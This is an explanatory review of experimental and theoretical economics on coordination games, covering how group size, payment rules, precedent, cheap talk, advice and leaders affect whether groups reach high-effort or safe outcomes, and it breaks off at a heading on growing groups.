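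The exact numbers can vary widely with who is playing, even when the payoffs are the same. With a safe payment of €7.50 and five of seven members needed for success, the calculated chance of success was 13% in Frankfurt, 83% in Barcelona and 68% in a set of sessions in Cologne, where most participants belonged to Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. The comparison is rough because the Barcelona sample was small and the Cologne sessions used lower stakes.

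### How a spread of first choices becomes a slide

If large groups begin with as much confidence as small ones, something has to happen between the first round and the last. Crawford gave an account of this in a model from 1995. In a simplified version, each player's next choice is

next choice = (1 − β) × (own last choice) + β × (group's last outcome) + personal shock

The number β, between 0 and 1, is how far players move towards the last outcome, which in a minimum-effort game is the lowest effort any player chose. The personal shock differs between players and can be positive or negative. It represents strategic uncertainty, because players who have seen the same history still expect different things to happen next.

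Say that first choices are spread around an average of 5 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of players are between 4 and 6. (For simplicity, let efforts be any number instead of whole numbers from 1 to 7.) The players are equally confident in every group, but a larger group is likelier to contain somebody far from the average. If β is one half, the average result is:

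| Players | Lowest first choice | Average choice in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Without further shocks, the players would converge on the lowest first choice. But new shocks scatter the choices again in each round, so some player ends up below the old minimum and the others follow. The decline stops only when players have become sure enough of each other for the shocks to die out. How far a group falls therefore depends on how quickly its members' expectations converge compared with how quickly the minimum falls.

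Under a median rule, the same shocks mostly cancel. The median choice in the first round is about 5 on average regardless of group size, so the players' choices converge without falling. A larger group stays closer to its starting point because its median varies less.

The model explains how effort can slide without anyone intending it or starting out pessimistic. It is less helpful about where groups start, since the researcher has to get the average and spread of the first choices from data. It also fails to explain why van Huyck and colleagues' fixed pairs climbed to effort 7, because in the model even two players drift down a little. A player with one partner might keep effort high for a few rounds to show the partner that it is safe. The equation leaves out this tactic, which would be much less promising with fourteen others to persuade.

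### Precedent

When players have all seen the last outcome, each knows what happened and knows that the others know it too. The outcome can therefore settle their doubts about what the others will do, and about whether the others have doubts themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. A precedent, an earlier outcome that shapes expectations, is often a group's most obvious focal point.

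Precedent reduces strategic uncertainty equally well when the equilibrium is bad. Members of a group stuck at effort 1 have little doubt about what the others will do in the next round. They are still unsure whether the others would join an attempt to raise effort.

The strength of precedent is hard to measure, because groups that reach a bad outcome may differ from the others to begin with. Al-Ubaydli tried to separate the effect of precedent from these initial differences. Groups of seven played the median stag hunt for two rounds, and then six of the seven split into two groups of three for a third round. When all seven players were people, precedent looked overwhelming. All twelve small groups repeated the outcome of the group they came from, which was good for six of them and bad for the other six.

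In other sessions, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same randomly chosen move, so chance decided the outcome of the first two rounds. The computers then left and the three people played on. All nine groups with a good precedent kept it, but only three of the ten with a bad precedent kept theirs. A good precedent raised the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points instead of 100. Al-Ubaydli argues that groups often get into a bad equilibrium because their members dislike risk, and that they still dislike it in the next round. A separate test with lotteries supports this, since participants who made the safe choice at first were more risk-averse on average.

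The 30-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only 19 groups and is significant only at the 8% level. It may also be too low for ordinary precedents. Everybody knew that chance had determined the computers' choices, so a bad outcome in those sessions was poor evidence of what the other people would do. In an all-human group, the last median gives players more information about each other because it comes entirely from their own choices.

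### Escape by chance

A group that follows precedent could stay in the same equilibrium forever if nobody ever made a mistake or tried something new. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied populations in which choices that have been doing better become more common, but in every period some players may also switch at random, whether by mistake or to experiment. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run when these random switches are very rare.

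We can identify that equilibrium by counting the mistakes it takes to leave each one. In the stag hunt considered here, the risky choice gives a payoff of 1,000 if the other player makes it too and 0 otherwise, while the safe choice always gives 800. Ten players each play this game in pairs with all the others. Each player chooses whatever would have done best in the last round, but makes the opposite choice by mistake 5% of the time.

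- If all ten intend to take the risk, two simultaneous mistakes are enough to end it. The other eight see that only seven of nine opponents took the risk, which is below the 80% they need, so they switch to the safe choice. This happens about once in 12 rounds.
- If all ten intend to play safe, nine of them have to make a mistake in the same round for the population to move to the risky choice and stay there. This happens about once in 50 billion rounds.

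Wherever it begins, this population ends up spending nearly all its time at the safe equilibrium, which is also the risk-dominant one. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, the same counting favours the better equilibrium when the hunters meet in pairs, because hunting stag is then worthwhile if more than 30% of the others do it. The conclusion depends on mistakes being about equally common in both equilibria. Players who experimented far more when doing badly could escape a bad equilibrium much more easily than the count implies.

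These long-run results can take a very long time to appear in a large population. With a hundred players, it takes 20 simultaneous mistakes to leave the risky equilibrium, and at the same 5% error rate this happens about once in ten million rounds. With a thousand players it takes 200, which in practice never happens. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concludes that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what they do. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* finds that, in a much wider class of games, the time a population needs to get close to an equilibrium can grow exponentially with its size when the random shocks are separate for each player.

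In games played in pairs, a larger group makes both good and bad equilibria more stable, but in a task that needs everyone, it stabilizes only the bad one. When fifteen people play the minimum-effort game with only efforts 1 and 7, and everyone is at 7, one person dropping to 1 by mistake is enough to make 1 the best choice for the others. But if everyone is at 1, fourteen people have to move up at once before 7 becomes the best choice for the last person. Adding members makes it more likely that someone drops by mistake and less likely that enough people move up together.

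Ellison shows that random mistakes change a group's choice much faster when players deal only with a few neighbours. If a thousand players of the 1,000-and-800 game form a circle and each cares only about the two people next to them, a player with one safe neighbour sees only half of their neighbours taking the risk, so playing safe is better. Two adjacent mistakes are then enough to start a change, compared with 200 simultaneous mistakes when everyone meets everyone. Each of the two players gives the other a reason to keep playing safe, and the people on either side follow in the next round. At a 5% error rate, such a pair occurs in about nine rounds out of ten, and the safe choice can spread around the whole circle within a few hundred rounds.

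Local contact speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not that is the better one. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, one neighbour who hunts stag is enough reason to join in, so stag hunting spreads. In games where the better equilibrium is the riskier one, keeping small groups closed may therefore be safer, because it stops cautious play from spreading in from outside. The laboratory experiments in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* are consistent with this. People in overlapping neighbourhoods around a circle reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium less often than people who interacted only within a closed group. The size of the neighbourhoods made no difference in the long run.

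## What experiments with people show about group size

Most of the theories above predict that a group that needs every member will do worse as it grows. They differ on how quickly this happens and whether the trouble starts with people's first choices or only after they have seen each other play. Experimenters can test these predictions by changing only the number of players. Few experiments manage this, so it takes some work to separate the effect of group size from other effects.

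### The 1990 experiment, stage by stage

Van Huyck and colleagues recruited undergraduates at Texas A&M University, who could earn from $5.74 to $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. The players couldn't talk, and after each round the experimenters normally announced only the lowest effort in the group. A player who had chosen 7 and heard that the lowest effort was 2 knew that the extra effort had been wasted, but not whether one person or ten had chosen 2.

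Some groups stopped after the first stage and others went on through several more. Crawford gives these results:

| Stage | Who played together | Cost per step of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 to 16 people | $0.10 | widely spread at first; 72% at effort 1 within ten rounds |
| 2 | the same people | nothing | 84% chose 7 at once; 96% by the fifth round |
| 3 | the same people | $0.10 | 84% at effort 1 within five rounds |
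| 4a | pairs with a fixed partner | $0.10 | 90% at effort 7 within seven rounds |
| 4b | pairs with a new partner each round | $0.10 | no clear trend |

Confusion probably doesn't explain the first stage, because nearly everyone in the second stage saw that 7 was the sensible choice when effort cost nothing. But five rounds of near-perfect coordination didn't keep effort high once it cost money again, and effort fell faster the second time. Perhaps this isn't surprising, since people who see others choose 7 for free learn little about who will choose it when it costs money.

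People played in pairs last, so those who climbed to 7 with a fixed partner had just sat through the collapse of a large group, and most had taken part in it. They weren't unusually trusting. When pairs played for the same payoffs but changed partners each round, effort drifted around a median of 5, according to Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*. The familiar contrast between pairs and large groups therefore combines two differences. With a fixed partner, you have only one person to worry about, and you can influence that person's future choices.

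Pairs and large groups also get different feedback. When players are told only the lowest effort, a player in a pair who chose the higher effort learns exactly what the partner did, while a player in a group of fifteen learns little about most of the other choices. In a few sessions the experimenters announced everyone's efforts, and Crawford concludes from these that fuller announcements would have made little difference.

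### When the median sets the reward

In a second set of experiments, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, let the median effort decide. Groups of nine played for these payoffs, in dollars:

payoff = 0.60 + 0.10 × (median effort) − 0.05 × (median effort − own effort)²

If everyone chooses 7, each player again earns 1.30, and every common effort is again an equilibrium. The safest choice is now 3, which pays at least 0.50 whatever the median is.

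With three minor exceptions, the groups converged completely on the median of their first round within five or ten rounds, rather than climbing to 7 or sinking to 3. That median was usually well short of the best outcome. One cautious player can't lower the median, so the others have no reason to follow. However, Al-Ubaydli's warning about precedent applies here. The first medians weren't randomly assigned, so a group that started low may have stayed low partly because its members were cautious.

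In one version, each participant played two median games at once, one in a group of nine and the other in a group of 27. The results didn't differ significantly from those of the ordinary version, so there was no sign that tripling the group size caused the decline seen under the minimum rule.

Devetag and Ortmann point out that the payoffs changed between 1990 and 1991, along with the switch from minimum to median, so the switch may not explain the whole difference in results. A player who chooses 7 when the group's result is 1 earns 0.10 in the minimum game but loses 1.10 in the median game. Because the penalty in the median game grows with the square of the distance between a player's choice and the group's result, players have a strong reason to stay close to the last result, whatever rule produced it. Devetag and Ortmann also suspect that the prospect of losing money made players' first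 choices more cautious.

### From two players to sixteen

Other economists filled in the sizes between 2 and 14. Knez and Camerer ran minimum-effort games with three and six players in 1994, Cachon and Camerer with nine in 1996, and Camerer and Knez with two and three in 2000. Roberto Weber, an economist who worked on growing groups, later collected these experiments alongside the original. The average efforts in the final round were:

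| Players | Average final effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.39 and 6.85 |
| 3 | 4.05 and 3.48 |
| 6 | 1.52 |
| 9 | 2.06 |
| 14 to 16 | 1.74 |

Nearly all of the fall in effort comes between two players and six. There is no trend above six, but effort has very little room to fall further because it can't go below 1. We therefore can't determine from these experiments whether a group of a hundred coordinates worse than a group of six.

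The 1990 pairs who kept their partners averaged 6.39, and adding one person brought the average down by more than two steps. Groups of three even ended below the 1990 pairs who changed partners every round, though differences between laboratories could explain some of that gap. The benefit of a fixed partner seems to weaken as soon as each player has two people to persuade instead of one.

### Changing the rule and the size separately

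An order statistic is a value chosen by its rank in a set, such as the lowest, second-lowest or median. In *Evidence on learning in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2007) held the payoff function constant and varied only group size and the order statistic that set the reward, so that they could separate the two effects. Groups had five or seven members, and the reward depended on either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest effort.

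Both changes affected players' first choices, and the order statistic had a larger effect than group size. The lottery experiment in Frankfurt seemed to support the idea that people begin equally confident in groups of any size, but this result counts slightly against it. Perhaps players anticipate some of the difficulty when the game will be repeated.

After the first round, groups facing identical rules went in different directions. Yi highlights the seven-player groups in which the second-lowest effort counted. Any two players could pull the result down, so this rule was nearly as harsh as one that counts the lowest effort. Even so, 2 of the 10 groups were moving toward the best outcome.

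These groups had 101 effort levels instead of 7, and about twice as many rounds as the earlier ones. A finer scale makes it cheaper to try a slightly higher effort, at least with payoffs like those of the 1991 median game. With seven levels, a player who goes one step above the median loses 5 cents, while each member gains 10 cents if the whole group moves up a step. If the same range is divided into 101 levels, a player loses only about a fiftieth of a cent by going one step above the median, and each member still gains more than half a cent if the group moves up together. The possible gain rises from twice the loss to about 33 times the loss.

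A finer scale doesn't have this effect in the original minimum-effort game. The cost of effort there is proportional to the step, so each member's gain when the whole group moves up a step only equals the cost of moving up alone, however small the step. Players might still experiment more freely when both amounts are tiny, but not because of the ratio of gain to cost, which stays the same. Coarse choices therefore better explain why some groups got stuck at a mediocre median than why others fell to effort 1.

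In *Coordination and Transfer* (2017), David Cooper describes a neater comparison between rules. He and John Van Huyck had bet five dollars on how people who had learned to coordinate in stag hunts would then play the minimum-effort game. Two groups of eight people each played 75 stag hunts, facing one opponent at a time, and both groups reached the better equilibrium. When all eight members of each group then played the minimum-effort game together, effort quickly fell to the lowest level, as Cooper had predicted.

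The population was the same size throughout, but a player needed to trust only one other person in each stag hunt and seven others in the minimum-effort game. The sample was very small, at two groups, and the two researchers thought the test was too demanding to show much about whether people carry a principle from one game to another.

The larger experiment that grew out of the bet kept groups at eight and used rules based on different order statistics, from the lowest to the highest of the other seven efforts. The rule affected effort more when a group kept the same rule throughout than when it changed at random. Experienced players with a fixed rule also chose higher efforts, especially when the rule was lenient. A lenient rule seems to take time to work, because people have to learn together that a few low choices do no harm.

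### Bank runs with up to ninety people

Laboratory groups in this literature seldom have more than 16 members. To study larger groups, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia for *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*. They recruited 1,246 people and compared groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90 over 50 paid rounds.

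The participants played depositors in a bank. Each had one unit of money and could withdraw it or wait. If everyone waited, each received 2. A withdrawal paid 1.54 while the bank had funds, and if everyone withdrew, each got 1. Withdrawals drained the bank, so the payoff from waiting depended on how many people withdrew: 1.88 if 10% did, 1.54 if 30% did, 0.92 if half did, and nothing once the share reached about 65%. Waiting was the better choice as long as fewer than 30% withdrew. In a second version, a withdrawal paid only 1.33, which raised that limit to 50%.

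No single depositor can ruin a bank of this kind, and the limit is the same share of the group at either size. None of the selection rules the researchers considered predicts any difference between 10 people and 80. Before each round, participants also saw a random announcement that many or few people would withdraw, and they knew it carried no information. Counting a group as settled if at least 80% of its members followed one pattern over the last ten rounds, the outcomes were:

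| Payment for withdrawing | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 5 withdrew, 5 waited, 2 followed the announcements | all 8 withdrew |
| 1.33 | all 6 waited | all 4 waited |

In the lower row, more than 80 strangers who couldn't talk to each other reached the best outcome in every group once the safe option paid a little less. Potential maximisation and the global-games rule both wrongly predict withdrawing, even at 1.33. A rule based on long-run learning with rare mistakes correctly predicts waiting, though 1.33 is exactly on its borderline.

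At 1.54, about the same share of people withdrew in large and small groups in the first paid round. The difference appeared one round later, when 18% of the people in large groups switched from waiting to withdrawing, compared with 10% in small groups.

Luck may have helped some small groups, because ten people can easily stay within a 30% limit on withdrawals by chance. But luck can't be the whole explanation. In the sessions that opened with an announcement of many withdrawals, about two thirds of participants withdrew in the first paid round, far above the limit. Three of the six small groups still avoided a permanent run, while all four large groups remained in one.

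Arifovic and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. One is that people may have less confidence in a large group. Between 16% and 22% of participants in the large groups wrote afterwards that they had planned to withdraw at first because it was safer, and hardly anyone in the small groups did. The other is that each person has less influence in a large group. In a group of ten, someone who makes the sacrifice of waiting changes the share of withdrawals by ten percentage points, which may be enough to make waiting worthwhile for the others, but in a group of eighty the change is only about one point.

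Belotti, Campioni and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination failure in experimental banks of different sizes*, found some of the same effects in much smaller groups. They ran a similar game with five, seven or ten depositors, using the same 35% limit for every size and forming new groups each round. About 40% of participants withdrew at first, whatever the size of the bank. Withdrawals then rose steadily towards 100% in banks of seven and ten, but stayed at about the same level in banks of five, where depositors never settled on a common choice.

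Simple arithmetic doesn't explain the split, because the three bank sizes began with roughly equal prospects. Under the payoffs, waiting is the better choice in a bank of five if at most one of the other four withdraws, in a bank of seven if at most two of the other six do, and in a bank of ten if at most three of the other nine do. If each of the others withdraws with probability 0.4, the chance that waiting is the better choice is 48%, 54% and 48%, respectively.

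People's willingness to go against the last result did differ with group size. Participants in banks of ten were 27% less likely than those in banks of five to make the choice that would have been wrong in the previous round, which usually meant waiting after a bad round. Belotti and colleagues read these choices as deliberate attempts to turn the group around. That fits the influence explanation, but the evidence comes from only two sessions for each size, and the banks in a session weren't independent of each other because the same 20 to 25 people were constantly reshuffled among them.

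### The case that failure is the exception

Devetag and Ortmann accept the 1990 result. They list several teams that reproduced the slide with the same payoffs and between 6 and 14 players, and others that reproduced it with similar payoffs. But they question how much to conclude from it, because they think the experimenters happened to combine several conditions that each make coordination harder, and that relaxing almost any of them helps.

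People choose the risky option more often when it promises more or when the effort costs less, and Goeree and Holt found this even in games of two and three players. Berninghaus and Ehrhart gave their groups more rounds and cut the pay per round in proportion, so a failed attempt at high effort cost little compared with what the group might still earn. Coordination improved, though not all the way to the best equilibrium, and first-round choices stayed the same. Finer choices also seem to help, but the experiments that offered them ran for longer too, so it is unclear which change improved coordination.

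Showing players everyone's choices appears to improve coordination in small groups, but it made little difference in a 1990 experiment or in one by Devetag.

Perhaps the best evidence for their view comes from a series of 75 stag hunts that Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio designed for a study published in 2000, and that Cooper and Van Huyck later used for their bet. The value of the safe choice changed every round and the labels were scrambled, so players couldn't repeat an earlier move and had to find a principle. In the rounds where the safe choice was risk dominant, players still chose the better equilibrium 65% of the time early on, and about 90% of the time in the last ten rounds of the series. Payoff dominance predicted their choices much better than risk dominance did, in a setting arguably closer to life than ten rounds of the same game.

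Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception outside the laboratory too. Members of real groups can usually talk, watch each other and deal with each other again, and the classic experiments removed these conditions. This is a sensible warning against treating the 1990 results as a general law. But they didn't measure how common failure is, and they say the existing experiments can hardly settle it, since experimenters seldom take their payoffs from real situations.

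The objection is weaker for large groups, because much of the encouraging evidence comes from pairs or from groups that got something extra, such as a chance to send messages. All eight large groups in the riskier bank still failed to coordinate, even with fifty rounds and a full count of withdrawals. Leng and colleagues (2018) and Gärtner and colleagues (2023) tested longer games and continuous adjustment of effort in minimum-effort games, and found that neither prevents the failure by itself. The critique's point about payoffs holds up best at every group size.

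### What counts as a group-size effect

Larger groups sometimes do worse in coordination games, but this isn't true of every kind of game. In social dilemma experiments where people chose how much to give to a common fund, Weimann and colleagues (2019) compared groups of 8, 60 and 100 people and found no significant difference in how much they gave, provided the benefit of giving was large enough to notice.

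When someone joins the minimum-effort game, one more person can lower each existing member's reward, and the newcomer's reward depends on all of them. A variant called the network minimum game separates these changes. Each player's reward depends on the lowest effort among themselves and other players the experimenter chooses.

Suppose the first of six players depends on nobody, the second on the first, the third on the second, and so on. The first player should choose 7, since extra effort earns them more than it costs. The second can predict that and should choose 7 too, and so should each later player. Everyone choosing 7 is therefore the only equilibrium, however long the line is. Adding one link, so that the first player depends on the last, closes a loop and makes every common effort from 1 to 7 an equilibrium again.

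In the laboratory, six-player groups with fixed positions played this game for ten rounds. "Few links" here means that each player depends on the one before, and "many links" that each depends on everyone before. The average final efforts were:

| | Few links | Many links |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 6.52 | 6.72 |
| One link added to close a loop | 4.90 | 2.08 |

In groups with many links, one additional dependency made the difference between near-perfect coordination and a collapse like the one in 1990. Limited feedback can't explain the collapse, because players saw everyone's effort after each round. Two groups of twelve with many links and no loop did even better, with every member choosing an effort of 7 in the final round.

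In rings of two, three, four and six players, where each person depends on just one other, effort levels ended at 4.50, 4.13, 4.13 and 4.90. These differences were not significant, so adding people to a ring did no measurable harm. The pairs did only moderately well, far below the fixed pairs of 1990. Harsher payoffs may be the reason, since a step of effort cost two thirds of what a step in the minimum brought in, compared with half in 1990.

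Coordination in games with a minimum rule seems to depend on how many people can each spoil a player's result while also depending, directly or through others, on what that player does. In the ordinary minimum-effort game, this number is always one less than the group size, so the two are easy to confuse. In a ring of a hundred people, the group would be large, but each player would depend directly on only one other person.

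The bank runs fit this account less well. No depositor could spoil the outcome alone, yet at 1.54 the groups of eighty did worse than the groups of ten. Lost influence seems the likelier cause, since a person who can't visibly move the group has little reason to take a loss trying. This kind of size effect can occur without a minimum rule, but it does need a safe option good enough to tempt people away, because at 1.33 nobody had to rescue the group.

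## Raising expectations: communication, leaders and gradual growth

If people hold back because they doubt each other, anything that makes them more confident in each other should help, even if the payoffs stay the same. A new group needs less help to avoid a coordination failure than an established group needs to escape a bad equilibrium its members have already experienced.

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had groups of nine play the minimum-effort game with van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs. Without any help, about 80% of people chose effort 7 in the first round. If players could choose only between 1 and 7, effort 7 would be a good bet when each of the other eight was at least 92% likely to choose it. If people's confidence in each other roughly matches what others do, a remedy has to raise that confidence from about 80% to 92% in a new group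 of nine, and from near zero in a group that has spent several rounds at effort 1. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, notes that when the lowest effort in large groups fell to 1 in the earlier experiments, it did not rise again while the payoffs stayed the same.

### Messages between two players

The simplest remedy is to let players tell each other what they intend to do. Economists call these messages cheap talk if they are free to send and not binding. In their 1992 experiment, Cooper and colleagues added cheap talk to the stag hunt in which two risk-takers get 1,000 each, a lone risk-taker gets 0 and the safe choice always pays 800. Players kept changing partners, so they couldn't build trust with one person. Devetag and Ortmann describe coordination failure as endemic without messages and still significant when only one player in each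 pair could send one. Letting both players send messages prevented it entirely in these new pairs.

The second message matters because taking the risk is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 80% sure that the other will take it too. If only Ann can send a message, Ben learns what she intends, but she has to guess whether he believed her, and he has to guess whether she is confident enough to keep her word. When both announce that they will take the risk, each has direct evidence of what the other intends.

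In theory, the messages may change nothing, because a player who expects everyone else to ignore them has no reason to pay attention to them. But the economist Joseph Farrell argued that people will follow announcements that together form an equilibrium, because the announcements make that equilibrium a focal point. Such a message is self-committing, meaning that a sender who expects others to believe it does best by doing what they announced.

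### Aumann's argument

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a self-committing message can still be worthless. His example slightly changes the stag hunt. Two risk-takers still get 1,000 each and a lone risk-taker still gets 0, but a player who plays safe now gets 900 if the other takes the risk and 700 if both play safe.

Suppose Ann tells Ben that she will take the risk.

- If she means it, she wants Ben to believe her, because she gets 1,000 if he takes the risk too and 0 if he doesn't.
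- If she secretly plans to play safe, she still wants Ben to believe her, because she gets 900 if he takes the risk and 700 if he doesn't.

Ann would say the same thing whatever she planned, so Ben learns nothing about her plan from her promise. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, explains that the message lacks a second property, called self-signalling, which means that the sender wants the other player to believe the message only when it is true. But when the safe choice always pays 800, a cautious Ann gains nothing by misleading Ben.

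Aumann's argument also applies to the minimum-effort game, in which large groups do so badly. A player who plans to choose 4 still has a reason to announce 7, because the player can only benefit if the others raise their efforts.

If Ann makes up her mind after speaking, she has no good reason to stick to a cautious plan once she has persuaded Ben, since 1,000 is more than 900. This objection to Aumann's argument doesn't work if she has already decided. Farrell thought the order would matter, and Gary Charness tested this in an experiment published in 2000. According to McDaniel, players coordinated better when they sent their messages before choosing than when they sent them afterwards. Aumann's argument thus seems to describe people who have already chosen better than people who are still deciding.

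Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) compared the two payoff schemes. Messages helped less in Aumann's version, which Devetag and Ortmann count as support for the argument. McDaniel calls the results inconclusive, because removing the incentive to mislead didn't reliably lead players to the better outcome. Many players apparently used their messages to agree on the safe choice.

The two games also differ in risk, as well as in how credible the messages are. To take the risk, a player needs to be 80% sure of the other player in the original game but 87.5% sure in Aumann's version, so messages have to raise players' confidence further there. Without messages, players did about equally well in both versions, which suggests that the extra risk alone made little difference. But it could still matter once a message has brought players close to taking the risk.

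McDaniel's own experiment has a similar complication. The game was sometimes a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes a stag hunt, and only one player in each pair knew which. That player could send a message, and benefited from it only in the version with the less risky stag hunt. This could be because the better choice in that stag hunt required only 40% confidence that the other player would make it too, instead of 67%, or because the message there was also self-signalling.

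Some theory gives more reason for optimism about cheap talk. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling model players who think only a limited number of steps ahead, and find that communication helps in a class of games that includes the minimum-effort game, where everyone prefers the same outcome and each player gains when others put in more effort. Speakers may also protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied leaders who knew more than their followers about the returns on a joint investment and often gained more from it. These leaders sometimes held back advice to invest, even when investing might have been profitable, so that followers would keep trusting them.

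### Messages in groups of nine

Two people can remove most of their doubts by exchanging promises, but a player in a group of nine has to rely on eight promises. Blume and Ortmann had all nine players send a number from 1 to 7 before each of eight rounds. Everyone then saw how many players had sent each number and chose an effort. Other groups played without messages. The researchers also tested the median game from 1991.

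| Game | Messages | Groups ending with a majority at 7 | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | no | 0 of 4 | $4.44 |
| Minimum | yes | 6 of 8 | $7.60 |
| Median | no | 2 of 8 | $8.76 |
| Median | yes | 7 of 8 | $9.75 |

Earnings are a better measure of success in the minimum game than whether a majority chose 7, because one low choice still lowers everyone's earnings. A player could make at most $10.40 over the eight rounds, and choosing 1 every time guaranteed $5.60. All four groups without messages averaged less than $5.60, and so did two of the eight groups with messages. The other six averaged between $7.26 and $10.40, and in one of them every player chose 7 in every round.

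About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round of the minimum game, with or without messages. But in three of the four groups without messages, one person chose 1, and effort soon fell. Messages seem to have helped mainly after such setbacks. A player who has just seen a low minimum can learn from the next messages that most of the group still plans to choose 7. Blume and Ortmann suggest that players used the messages to negotiate over several rounds.

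In the first round, 86% of the players who announced 7 in the minimum game kept their promise and chose it. But if eight people each keep a promise 86% of the time, independently of each other, all eight keep it only about 30% of the time. Choosing 7 in the first round was therefore risky even when everyone had announced it, although a player who broke the promise by choosing 6 did much less harm than one who chose 1.

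In two of the minimum-game groups, messages failed to produce a majority choosing 7. One group fell to the lowest effort, and the other settled around 4 and 5. Many players in these groups announced 7 and then chose a lower number, as Aumann's argument would suggest. The argument also implies that cheap talk should work better in the median game, where a player who wants to choose 4 would prefer a median of 5 to one of 7 and so has less reason to exaggerate. But messages helped more in the minimum game. Aumann's argument may help explain why talk fails in some groups, but it doesn't imply that talk is useless.

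Blume and Ortmann's players could send messages from the first round, so the experiment tests whether messages can prevent coordination failure. Blume and Ortmann ask whether messages would still work after players had gone a few rounds without them.

### Advice that everyone knows about

A group can also get its expectations from people who played before. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher had each player in an eight-person minimum-effort game leave advice for a successor. Advisers also received a payment equal to their successor's earnings, which gave them good reason to make the advice useful. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) summarise the results as showing that advice improved coordination if it was good enough and was common knowledge.

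Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private advice doesn't create common knowledge, which can make it ineffective. Suppose eight players with van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs choose between efforts 1 and 7. Each privately gets a note recommending 7, and each note persuades its reader with probability 0.9. The probability that all seven other players choose 7 is then only 48%, which is slightly too low to justify following the note. Players who realise this have a reason to ignore the advice even if they agree with it.

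If somebody reads the same advice aloud, the players know that everyone received it, but they still have to guess whether everyone will act on it. The quality of the advice presumably affects that guess, because vague or cautious advice gives the group nothing definite to expect.

Knowledge may not always have to be fully common. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Bangun and colleagues with a stag hunt that pays 8 to successful risk-takers, 1 to a lone risk-taker and 5 for the safe choice. When the experimenter recommended the risk, players reached the better equilibrium whether knowledge of the recommendation was common or only almost common. Devetag and Ortmann suspect that the results differ because this game was simpler. The risk was also fairly mild, since a player needed only 57% confidence of success to take it.

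Both experiments used advice to prevent failure among new players. The successors in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiment may have heard about a previous group's poor results, but they hadn't played those rounds themselves.

### A leader's speech

A leader who speaks to the whole group might give everyone the same expectation. Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, tested this in small and large groups. The groups played eight rounds of a weakest-link game, according to Weber (2015) in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*. After the second round, a randomly chosen leader stood at the front of the room and gave a short speech to persuade everyone to make the choice that would be best for all of them. The experimenters suggested what the leader could say.

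Small groups succeeded and large groups failed, as the researchers had predicted from earlier experiments. Yet participants credited the leaders of small groups and blamed the leaders of large ones. Leaders were assigned to small or large groups at random, so those in large groups should have been no worse on average. The researchers called this mistake an illusion of leadership.

One public speech did little in large groups, although messages often helped Blume and Ortmann's groups of nine. In their game, everyone announced a plan before every round. A leader's speech makes the leader's wishes common knowledge but gives almost no information about how the listeners will respond. One-way messages in pairs have a similar problem, but in a large group the leader and each listener have many silent people to worry about.

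Timing could also explain part of the difference. The leader spoke after the group had played two rounds. In a large group, those rounds had probably gone badly, so the leader was partly trying to recover from a bad start.

### Managers who took over failing groups

Brandts and Cooper studied how to rescue firms whose employees fail to coordinate. In their experiment, four employees in each firm first played a weakest-link game without a manager and almost always fell into coordination failure. Another participant then joined as manager. The manager could see the lowest effort but not each employee's choice, and the employees knew only their own effort and the lowest.

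Employees chose how many hours to work hard each week, from 0 to 40 in steps of 10. An employee's pay, in pesetas, was

pay = 200 − 5 × (own effort) + *B* × (lowest effort)

where *B* is a bonus rate set by the manager. At the lowest rate of 6, an employee who moves from 0 to 10 hours gives up 50 pesetas and gets back 60 if the other three move too. The net gain is only 10, so the employee has to be 94% sure of each of the others for the move to break even. All four have just watched the group sit at zero.

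In some sessions, managers could only change the bonus. In others they could also send employees any message they liked, and in a third set employees could write back. Effort and managers' profits rose as participants gained more ways to communicate. The most effective kinds of message raised profits by more than 30% on average, while larger bonuses cost managers slightly more than they brought in.

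Good messages were simple. They asked everyone for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it and assured employees, truthfully or not, that the pay was good. Complicated plans covering several rounds worked less well. When employees could write back, their most valuable contribution was advice on what the manager should tell the others. An employee who gave such advice also benefited, because the manager could pass on the request to everyone at once.

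Managers in Barcelona did worse than managers in Cleveland, mostly in the sessions with messages, and the two groups wrote different kinds of messages. The chance to send messages is therefore only part of the remedy, because some people use it much better than others.

This is good evidence that talk can help a group leave a bad equilibrium, but only for a group of four. Brandts and Cooper chose that size because they expected two employees to recover too easily and a very large group to be almost impossible to turn around. A manager's success with four people therefore doesn't contradict the failure of leaders in larger groups.

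Employees can sometimes lead a recovery themselves. Brandts and Cooper report that when group members can see each other's efforts, one or two often raise their own sharply, apparently hoping the rest will follow, and this works reasonably well. It can't work when the group sees only the lowest effort, because nobody can see that someone has raised theirs.

### Growing a group from two to twelve

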